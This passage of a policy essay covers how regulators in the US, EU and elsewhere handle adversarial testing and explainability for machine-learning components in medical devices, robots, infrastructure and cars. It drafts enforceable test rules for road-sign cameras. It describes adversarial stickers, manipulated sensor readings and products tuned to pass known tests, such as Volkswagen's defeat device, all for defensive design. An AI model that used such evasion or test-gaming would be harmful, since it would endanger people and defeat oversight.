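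The draft warns that heat maps and similar tools could "significantly mislead users" and recommends that makers who offer them test them with the people who will use them. This is more useful than a general call for explanations, because a test with users could reveal problems before sale. In the American experiment with biased models, for example, heat maps didn't make up for the harm to clinicians' accuracy. But a test with users doesn't establish fidelity, since radiologists might make better decisions with a map that simply outlines the lungs, whatever the model relied on.

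FDA also says that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. A warning that a model performs badly on images from one type of scanner doesn't help a hospital that has no other scanner. The draft also argues for transparency by noting that suitable information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. This argument is weaker, because greater willingness is good for safety only if the device deserves people's trust.

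The public learns less than FDA does. The draft recommends that public summaries describe the type of model, its limitations, the data and the statistical confidence of its predictions. It doesn't list robustness or attack tests among the items to include, and makers may leave out trade secrets. Counts of how many authorised devices disclose robustness tests are hard to find, and summaries that follow the draft wouldn't make counting much easier.

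### Changing the model after approval

A device maker can agree with FDA in advance on changes to a device. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and validate them, and what effects they could have. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission for each one.

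The maker of software that reads X-rays might plan to retrain it every year on images from new scanners, and to release a new version only if its accuracy stays above a stated level. If the plan also included an attack test before each release, the software would get regular adversarial testing on terms that FDA had reviewed. The plan could also speed up repairs, but makers choose whether to propose one.

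FDA's power to require monitoring after sale depends on how the device reached the market. Many devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan for these devices. But it can make monitoring a condition of authorization for new types of device and for high-risk devices that need full approval.

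The advice is at an earlier stage for devices that write text or hold conversations. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess the risks of generative AI in medical devices and monitor the devices after sale. The agency plans to draft guidance.

### Machinery and robots

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and, unlike the FDA's guidance, is binding. For example, if a robot arm packs boxes beside people and slows down when its camera detects a hand, its maker must protect the safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption. The arm must also collect evidence of interference with that software.

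This would cover someone who replaces the camera model's weights. It fits less well if a pattern on a glove hides the hand from the camera, because the software and stored data stay intact. A separate requirement comes closer to covering the glove. Where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. The wording doesn't depend on whether the attacker touches the electronics, so it is a better basis for adversarial testing than the UN's vehicle cybersecurity regulation, although it sets no test, pass mark or testing interval.

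According to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which contains the text Parliament adopted, measures against malicious third parties should be proportionate and limited to protecting the product's safety.

The regulation also contains an unusually direct duty to explain, which applies to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, these machines must communicate to operators, in terms they can understand, what they are going to do and why. A robot could project its next movement onto the floor, giving a worker time to step back. The reasons for a movement are harder to check. Driving models have produced plausible reasons that had little influence on the path they chose, and the regulation doesn't specify how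 to test whether a robot's stated reasons influence what it does.

Control systems of self-evolving machines must also allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions, and that data must be kept for a year. This helps investigators, but how much will depend on whether the data includes the camera images or only the robot's commands.

### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

Most makers of machinery can assess their own products, at least if they follow harmonised standards. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that always need an outside assessment. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions.

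The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a commercial blog, points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also the far more common models that learn during training and then stay fixed. The recitals give some support to the narrow reading, since they describe machines that can learn to perform new actions. The purpose of an outside assessment supports the broad reading, because an inspector can't trace a requirement to the weights of a frozen network any more easily than to those of one that is still learning.

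The meaning of "self-evolving" also affects whether the new AI requirements apply. The 2026 amendments moved machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable rules, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* quotes the new text, which covers AI systems that count as high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. A system is high-risk under that article only if the product needs an outside assessment. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen models, the packing robot's hand detector could therefore be exempt from both the outside assessment and the new AI requirements, unless the robot needs an assessment for another reason.

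That would be a strange result, because freezing a model doesn't make it harder to fool, though it is good practice and EASA insists on it for aircraft. The Commission could remove the doubt with a sentence of guidance, ideally before January 2027, rather than after makers have designed products around the narrow reading.

Retraining may require a new assessment if it counts as a substantial change. Under the recitals, a change is substantial if the maker hadn't foreseen or planned it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. A maker that plans its retraining in advance may therefore avoid a new assessment. This resembles the FDA's change plans, except that no authority has to review the plan beforehand if the machine is self-assessed.

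### Standards for robots and learned components

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. The revision makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit, adds rules for robots that share a workspace with people, and covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. The standard is voluntary for manufacturers.

Its most useful protection against adversarial examples may be the limits on force and pressure, which have nothing to do with AI. A robot designed for contact with people has to stay within those limits whatever its camera detects. The maker also has to assess the whole application, including the tool and the object the robot handles.

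ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, deals with learned components more directly. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Makers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards aren't enough, but other methods can supply the missing evidence. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known.

The report also distinguishes between uses of the technology. A network that decides when the packing robot must stop is part of the safety function. If a laser scanner stops the robot independently and the network only chooses which box to pick up, the network needs much less evidence, as long as it can't interfere with the scanner. Runtime assurance relies on the same reasoning.

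TR 5469 discusses explainability and resistance to malicious inputs, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them, and has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It too would be voluntary unless a law or contract referred to it.

### Power grids, railways and nuclear plants

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as pumping at a waterworks. The guidance is mainly for organisations that run such systems.

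The guidance tells operators to understand the risks of AI, decide whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and keep people able to oversee and override it. It treats poor explainability as a risk because staff may be unable to diagnose a fault. It also covers manipulated data and advises strongly against letting language models make safety decisions. The advice is sensible, but nobody checks whether operators follow it. An operator may also lack the access needed to run a strong attack test, since the supplier holds the model's weights. The operator would have to negotiate for access or test results when buying the system.

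The binding rules for the North American grid are older and more general. Under the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, operators must assess the vulnerabilities of their more important control systems at least every 15 months. They must also actively assess the systems with the highest impact at least every 36 months, where technically feasible. Regulators can fine operators that don't comply.

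This is a duty to test at fixed intervals, which the AI rules for cars, aircraft and medical devices lack, but it concerns networks, accounts and software settings. If a learned component adjusts the voltage on part of the grid, an attacker could slightly change several sensor readings while keeping each within its normal range. The operator could pass every vulnerability assessment without having tested the model against this attack. In the EU, the AI Act will cover such attacks on the grid's safety components from December 2027.

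European railways have a stronger outside check. Under the EU's common safety method for risk assessment, a company that makes a significant change to the railway must analyse the hazards, and an independent body assesses the work. The company can justify a risk by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. A camera that looks for obstacles on the track may have neither a suitable code nor a comparable predecessor. The company must then estimate how often the camera will miss something, and that estimate is of little use against an attacker.

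Nuclear regulators have the most power to refuse an AI system. In September 2024 the British, American and Canadian regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper bases the level of care needed on the consequences of a failure and how much autonomy the system has. A tool that helps staff search maintenance records needs little evidence, while one that could shut down a reactor, or prevent a shutdown, needs a great deal. The paper emphasises designs that limit the effects of AI failures, because established ways of estimating failure rates don't suit machine-learned components.

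The paper creates no new duties, but nuclear licences already impose some. In the United States, for instance, an operator needs approval before making a change that could cause equipment important to safety to malfunction with a result its safety analysis hasn't covered. An operator would struggle to show that a neural network in a reactor's protection system couldn't cause such a malfunction, so it would have to persuade the regulator to approve the change. The regulator could ask for explanations, attack tests or a conventional backup.

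### Why some duties are stronger than others

| | Explanation | Resistance to attack | Who checks | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical devices (US) | Information on performance and limits; test explanation tools with users | Security of connected devices; consider attacks on the model | FDA, usually before sale | General security and labelling duties are; the AI advice isn't |
| Machinery (EU) | Self-evolving machines must communicate planned actions and reasons | Withstand foreseeable malicious attempts | Outside body for self-evolving safety functions; otherwise often the maker | Yes, from January 2027 |
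| Critical infrastructure | Mostly advice to operators | Regular security checks on the US grid; advice on attacks against models | Varies: grid and nuclear regulators, independent bodies for rail | General safety and security rules are; the AI guidance isn't |

Much of the difference comes from whether a system needs approval before it goes into use. FDA's draft isn't binding, but a company waiting for permission to sell an X-ray reader has a good reason to address the questions in it. A water company doesn't need such approval, so ignoring the December 2025 guidance won't delay its use of a system.

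A nuclear regulator also oversees few enough plants to study a proposed change for months. Machinery makers release too many products for outside bodies to examine each one that way, so EU law makes outside assessment compulsory for only a few categories. Exempting a conveyor belt is reasonable, but those categories need to be defined carefully, and the gap in the definition of "self-evolving" is a problem.

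Binding texts also tend to be vague about AI because legislators want wording that will last, while agencies can revise their advice as attacks change. So the documents that describe evasion and data poisoning most clearly are mostly not binding on makers. The AI requirements that the Commission has to add to machinery law by August 2028 could be an exception, since they must reflect the AI Act's duty to guard against adversarial examples. Those requirements will matter for the packing robot only if its frozen hand detector counts as high-risk.

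## How could a testing or explanation duty be written so that it can be enforced?

An inspector can enforce a duty only if the rule defines failure, and most binding rules leave that to the manufacturer. Rule-makers therefore have to decide what to measure, which attacks to include, when a result expires, who does the testing and who sees the results. Regulators and testing bodies have made similar choices for banks, diesel engines and crash tests, though none of these cases closely resembles testing a camera that reads road signs.

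### Method, result or process?

A rule could prescribe a method, such as attacking the network that reads road signs with AutoAttack, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Compliance would be easy to check, and every manufacturer would face the same test. But a car could pass and still drive through a stop sign with stickers on it, because the test allows only faint changes to pixels.

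A rule could instead require a result, for example that stickers must not make a car run a stop sign. The maker could meet it by hardening the network, adding a map or having the car approach junctions more slowly. But someone has to design a fair way to measure the result, and makers will then optimise their cars for that measurement.

A duty could also require a management process for finding and fixing weaknesses, as the UN's vehicle cybersecurity regulation does. A process can adapt to new attacks without a change in the law, and it suits products whose resistance to attack nobody knows how to measure. However, good procedures don't guarantee a good product. In the UK's CBEST programme, hired attackers try to break into the live systems of major financial firms. According to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), the firms rated their own handling of intelligence about attackers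 above target in every area. Yet in that year's 13 tests, the attackers exploited weak passwords and login details that staff kept in spreadsheets. The ratings didn't cover passwords, so a regulator who read only the ratings would have missed these basic problems.

For the camera that reads road signs, the duty seems best based mainly on results, because anyone can see whether a car stopped. Staging an attack on a working power grid would be much harder, so a grid operator might have to rely on simulations and a sound process.

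### How Volkswagen beat a known test

American emissions law also requires a result, and Volkswagen got around it with software that detected when a car was being tested. In normal driving, its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. About 590,000 cars in the United States had the software. Worldwide, 11 million did, and the scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

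A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA wrote to all manufacturers, telling them to expect extra tests under any driving conditions that a car could reasonably meet in normal use (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). The agency refused to reveal what those tests were, according to *EPA to Test Other Diesels*. The emission limits stayed public, but manufacturers no longer knew every test the agency would use to check compliance.

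Proving afterwards that a company cheated is slow and uncertain. In 2026 the High Court in London rejected most of the claims that Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan had used illegal defeat devices, though it found limited breaches (Gulf News, *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*, 2026). Most of the disputed designs may have been lawful, but the ruling came more than ten years after the scandal began. A regulator can act faster if the rule covers how the car performs outside the standard test, whatever the designers intended.

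A manufacturer can also fit its product too closely to a test without any deceit. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, began testing a crash in which only the driver's-side front corner of a car hits a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute tried the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn that rating on the passenger side.

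Learned components are especially prone to this, because developers can train them on the test. A network trained on the official stickers may recognise them all and still fail on a new design. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from an intergovernmental transport body, warns that known scenarios can lead manufacturers to overfit, and recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising them. The National Academies' committee would have a panel of experts do this, adding situations in which systems had recently failed.

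### Should the threat model be fixed?

A fixed threat model gives makers fair notice of what their products must withstand. It also lets buyers compare this year's cars with last year's and gives courts a definite standard to apply. Its weakness is that attackers can use attacks it doesn't cover.

By contrast, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target that firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure. An outside company first researches the firm's likely attackers, typically for about four weeks. The testers then attack the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks without the knowledge of the staff who defend them. Afterwards both sides replay the attack together to learn from it.

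This is much more realistic than a standard test, but results from banks that face different attacks can't be compared, and it would be hard to set a common pass mark. Under DORA, which doesn't set one, the authority certifies that the firm carried out the test properly, and the firm must plan how to fix what the testers found. That works for a bank under constant supervision, but an authority that has to approve or reject a car needs a clearer result.

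A rule for the sign camera could specify what an attacker may do to the sign without disclosing the patterns used in the test. Makers would know, for instance, that stickers may cover a fifth of the sign, but wouldn't see the stickers in advance. American emissions tests now similarly combine a public limit with undisclosed test conditions.

### A draft test for the road-sign camera

The following draft uses illustrative numbers, which a real rule-maker would have to justify with trials.

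| Element | Draft rule |
| --- | --- |
| Permitted alteration | Printed stickers on up to 20% of the sign's face. At least 19 of 20 drivers must still recognise the sign in a photograph taken from the car's braking distance. |
| Attacker's knowledge | The testers have the network's weights and know its defences. |
| Approach | The car starts 100 metres from the sign, at 30 or 50 km/h. |
| Lighting | Midday, low sun, dusk, and night with headlights |
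| Failure | The car crosses the stop line without having stopped. |
| Runs | 300, each with a different pattern and a random choice of speed and lighting |
| Pass mark | No failures, and no single pattern that works in three of ten repeat runs |
| Check on overcaution | At most three needless stops in 300 runs past other signs with similar stickers |

The rule measures what the car does instead of what the network outputs, so a tracker or a second sensor can help the car pass. The testers would remove the sign from the car's map, as if it were temporary. The 20 drivers keep the test fair, because a careful human couldn't be expected to stop for a sign that the stickers have made unreadable. Without the check on overcaution, a car could pass by stopping at every sign it sees.

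Outside experts would first spend 20 working days using the model's weights to design at least 1,000 adversarial patterns. Each of the 300 runs would then use a pattern drawn at random from this pool. If no run fails, the failure rate across the pool is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule.

That figure applies only to this attack procedure, with these testers, their tools, and the chosen mix of speeds and lighting. It doesn't cover an attacker who projects an image onto the sign or has a better method for designing stickers. The bound is also looser for night driving alone, at about 4%, because with four kinds of lighting only about 75 runs take place at night. Bringing it down to 1% would take 300 runs at night.

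The patterns also have to differ from one another. If the testers used 30 patterns ten times each, a clean result would show only that at most about 10% of patterns work, because they would have tried only 30. An average also isn't enough, because attackers can choose the best pattern. If one pattern in the pool of 1,000 always worked, the 300 random draws would miss it 70% of the time. The draft therefore also fails a car if the experts find any pattern that works in three of ten repeat runs, whether or not it was drawn.

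Allowing no failures is simple but harsh. A car that fails in only one run in 1,000 would fail the 300-run test 26% of the time. Allowing one failure in 473 runs gives the same 1% bound, and that car would pass 92% of the time. The extra runs may be worthwhile, because otherwise makers will want to repeat tests that they consider unlucky. Repeats weaken the result, because a car with a 1% failure rate has only about a 5% chance of passing the 300-run test once, but about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Makers should therefore have to register each attempt in advance and report every result.

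At five minutes a run, 300 runs take 25 hours. Dusk and low sun don't last long, so a track would have to spread the testing over several days, but that is still feasible.

### When should a maker have to test again?

Calendar deadlines are the easiest to plan for and enforce. DORA requires a threat-led test at least every three years, and the authority can ask a firm to test more or less often, depending on its risk (Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022) reproduces the article). But if a car were tested on the same three-year schedule and researchers published a new attack the week after a test, the car could remain exposed to it for almost three years.

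Retesting after each model update would catch weaknesses introduced by retraining. *DORA*, from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, lists larger changes, incidents and upgrades as triggers for ordinary security tests, in addition to at least one test a year for critical systems. But for a car that gets new software every month, a full track test each time would be expensive and might lead the maker to delay an urgent repair.

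Requiring a test whenever a new attack appears would follow the risk most closely, but someone has to decide which attacks count. Most published attacks on traffic-sign recognition failed on commercial cars, and AI agents can now invent new attack algorithms on their own, so makers could face a constant stream of irrelevant tests.

A workable rule for the sign camera could combine all of these:

- Before releasing an update that changes the network's weights, the maker replays a library of earlier attacks in simulation. It may release an urgent security fix first and run the replay within 30 days.
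- The full track test takes place every two years, or sooner if the maker changes the camera or the network's design.
- The authority keeps a list of new attacks that an independent laboratory has reproduced on at least one commercial car. Makers have 60 days to test their own cars against each addition.

If a car fails a test, the maker should have to repair it by a fixed date or restrict the feature, for instance by limiting it to warning the driver. Otherwise a company could meet the testing duty indefinitely with a car that keeps failing.

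### Who should do the testing?

The maker, a paid assessor or a state laboratory could run the tests. The maker knows the system best, already has the model's weights and can test every update cheaply. But it wants to sell the car, and developers are often poor at breaking their own defences. A paid assessor brings an outside view and experience with other products, but may be lenient because it depends on its clients for future work. A state laboratory doesn't depend on clients, but the people who can design strong attacks mostly work for private companies, and ITF describes this concentration of AI skills as a challenge for public authorities.

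Under DORA, firms may use their own testers but must bring in outside testers for every third test, while the euro area's most significant banks must always use outside testers (Cyberday, *Article 26*, 2022). At one test every three years, a smaller firm could go nine years between outside tests, which would be far too long for a car whose network changes several times a year.

The DORA rules protect independence in other ways that would transfer well. The authority takes part in every phase of the test and checks the bank's choice of testers. The company that researches the threats must always be external, and nobody on its team may also defend the bank's systems. The European Commission also encourages authorities to keep officials who manage a test from supervising the same bank during the test, unless the authority is short of staff. This separation should make it easier for the bank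 to be open about its weaknesses.

For the sign camera, the maker could run the replays before each update, and an outside team approved by the authority could carry out the full test. To keep the maker from shopping around for a lenient team, the authority could assign one from a list and let the maker object only to a conflict of interest. The state would still need a small laboratory for spot checks. The laboratory should buy its test cars from ordinary dealers, because a maker could supply one specially prepared for the test.

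### Should the results be public?

Publishing test results lets buyers reward safer products. Manufacturers strengthened the corners of their cars to do better in an American crash test that no law required them to pass. The National Academies' committee would like a publicly funded body to publish regular safety analyses of systems that use machine learning, much as crash-test results are published now.

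A detailed report on a sticker that fooled an AI system could help someone cause a crash, whereas crash-test results don't. The European Central Bank (ECB) ran a cyber stress test on 109 banks in 2024. It didn't name the banks in its results, and it gave few details of their weaknesses to avoid helping hackers, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB’s Cyber Security Test Shows ‘Room for Improvement’ for Banks* (2024). UK regulators used to share findings from CBEST cyber tests only with the participating firms, but they now publish a summary that names no firms (Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023)).

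Secret tests can still change behaviour. *Disciplining Digital Risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) used confidential data to study how banks responded to the ECB's test, which did not directly affect how much capital they had to hold. Spending on cybersecurity rose by about 45% on average after the ECB announced the test. Banks that had been spending less than similar banks increased their spending by 81% relative to the others. This increase was concentrated among the low-spending banks that supervisors followed up intensively. There was no statistically significant change among those that got little attention.

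The study is encouraging but doesn't show that the banks became harder to attack. It measures spending, and the exercise tested banks' ability to recover from an attack rather than prevent one. Three of the six researchers work at the ECB, which ran the test. There is even less evidence on DORA's penetration tests because the ECB published its guide for the largest banks only in November 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*, 2025).

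British experience suggests that finding weaknesses may not be enough. In Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, the consultant Carl Hunt points out that many problems in the CBEST findings have persisted for years. The tests don't cover the same firms every year, so each firm may have fixed its own problems while others kept making the same mistakes. If so, the rest of the industry isn't learning much from the summaries.

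For cars, the authority could publish the model version, the date, the permitted alterations and whether the car passed. It could keep the patterns that fooled the car secret until the maker has fixed the weakness, but share them confidentially with other makers, whose cars may have the same weakness.

### An explanation duty written as tasks

A rule that requires "an explanation" invites plausible heat maps, and a rule that requires a particular kind of heat map may require an unreliable one. The rule could instead name the people who need the explanation and what they must be able to do with it. The maker would be free to use logs, simulations, heat maps or a readable model. For the sign camera, a draft might look like this:

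| Audience | Task | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accident investigator | Rerun a recorded drive on the exact version of the model, then remove a sticker or a pole from the scene and report whether the car's response changes | Within five working days, the rerun matches the car's original response in 19 of 20 staged incidents |
| Certifier | Tell which of ten versions of the network rely on a misleading cue | At least nine of ten correct |
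| Supervising driver | Notice in time that the car hasn't registered a stop sign | More drivers brake in time than in a group without the display, and needless takeovers don't increase |

The investigator's task mainly requires good records. It would force the maker to keep the sensor data and the old versions of its software.

To set up the certifier's task, an outside team would toss a coin for each of the ten networks to decide whether to secretly retrain it to rely on something irrelevant, such as the pole under the sign. A certifier who guessed which networks had been retrained would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. The test checks whether the maker's tools show what a network relies on, so a method that draws the same convincing outline for every network wouldn't help the certifier tell them apart. The certifier would run the tools personally, so that the maker couldn't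 hand over prepared pictures.

This test has weaknesses too. A planted cue may be easier to find than one the network picked up by accident, and the tools might work only on the kinds of cue that makers expect. Retraining ten versions of a large driving model would also be expensive, so the rule might have to allow smaller modifications of the existing network.

The driver's task only makes sense if a person supervises the car, and the experiment needs enough drivers. If 85% of drivers brake in time without the display and 95% do with it, testers would need about 140 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An experiment with a dozen drivers per group would probably miss it, and a maker could then argue that a useless display was as good as a useful one.

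Tasks take more work to set up than a required technique and leave more to the assessor's judgement. Makers could also tailor their displays to the hazards in the test, so the authority should vary the hazards as it varies the stickers. The advantage of tasks is that a failure is definite, for example when an investigator cannot rerun a crash.

### Cost, assessors and small firms

Few public figures exist on the cost of these tests, but DORA's minimum requirements show roughly how much work they involve. A test needs at least three outside testers for 12 weeks and two threat researchers for about four weeks. If they all worked full time, that would be 44 person-weeks, not counting the bank's own staff. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act estimated that verifying a high-risk system would cost €3,000 to €7,500, which would pay for very little of this kind of testing.

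A team of three would spend 12 person-weeks on the 20-day search in the draft test, plus the time on the track. If the whole test cost €300,000, a maker of 100,000 cars would pay €3 per car, but a start-up with 500 delivery robots would pay €600 per robot.

DORA spares smaller firms from threat-led tests. Payment companies, for example, normally need one only if they handle more than €150 billion of transactions in each of two consecutive years. A threshold based on company size would be a mistake for physical products, since a small supplier's camera may end up in a million cars. The number of units in use and the harm that each could do would be better criteria. Small firms could also share costs. DORA allows several firms to take part in one pooled test, and carmakers that buy the same camera could share the search for attacks. Each would still have to test how its own car responds.

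Finding qualified testers may be harder than paying for them. DORA requires a lead tester with at least five years' experience, two colleagues with at least two years each, and five references from earlier tests. In exceptional circumstances, a firm may hire less qualified people if it takes measures to control the extra risk. So lawmakers expected that qualified testers might sometimes be unavailable, even though penetration testing is an established profession. Far fewer people have tested whether printed stickers can fool a car's camera, and requiring five references would exclude almost all of them.

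A duty could therefore start with the products that could do the most harm and expand as more testers gain experience. The UK did something similar for banks. It still runs only a small number of CBEST tests each year, and in 2024 it introduced a complementary scheme for a wider range of firms. AI tools that design attacks may also reduce the shortage of testers, although people still have to do the physical work, such as printing stickers and driving the car.

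### Access to models and trade secrets

Strong tests need the network's weights, which are among a maker's most valuable secrets. An outside tester could leak them to a competitor or an attacker. The maker could also reasonably object that a real attacker wouldn't have the weights.

In the bank tests, when testers get stuck for lack of time, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can examine the next stage of the attack. A criminal might spend a year getting that far, but the testers have only weeks. Giving testers the weights of a sign camera's model serves the same purpose, because it saves them the months an attacker might spend copying the model.

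The European Commission treats the testers' access to sensitive information as a risk the bank must manage. Testers must carry professional insurance, delete compromised passwords securely and keep the results confidential. For a camera, the maker could also keep the weights on its own computers and let the testers run their attacks there. A supplier that doesn't want the carmaker to see the model could give access directly to the testers and the authority. The rule shouldn't allow a maker to refuse access and then present the failure of a weaker attack as a pass.

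### Would a mandate freeze weak methods into law?

Critics can point out that today's attack tests and explanation methods are immature. If a law had required neuron coverage in 2017 or guided backpropagation in 2018, companies might still be producing that evidence even though researchers have since lost confidence in it. Companies would also have less reason to develop better methods, and their engineers would have less time for other safety work.

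This objection is strong against a law that prescribes a technique, but weaker against the drafts above, which name no attack algorithm or explanation method. Testers can use a better way to design stickers as soon as researchers find one, and makers who adopt an explanation method that reveals misleading cues more reliably will find it easier to pass the certifier's task.

Legislation can also state the general duty and leave the details to other documents. It could require that foreseeable alterations to a sign don't make the car run it, while an annex that the authority reviews every two years could set the 20% limit and the number of runs. The National Academies' committee finds that neither standards nor regulations change particularly quickly, and sees guidance documents as one way to address this. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), on which the bank tests are based, similarly sets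 a common method but lets each country adapt it.

Some of the objection remains. The permitted alteration will go out of date, perhaps because attackers move from stickers to small screens, and officials may be slow to revise the annex. An expiry date would help, since the authority would then have to justify renewing an old threat model. A legislature should also limit how much it leaves to guidance, because a maker that faces fines or a sales ban is entitled to know what the law requires.

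The law should also state that passing the test doesn't excuse a maker from fixing a weakness it knows about, because makers will be tempted to treat a pass as proof of safety. Without that rule, a maker that learned of a working attack the day after its test could leave its cars exposed until the next test.
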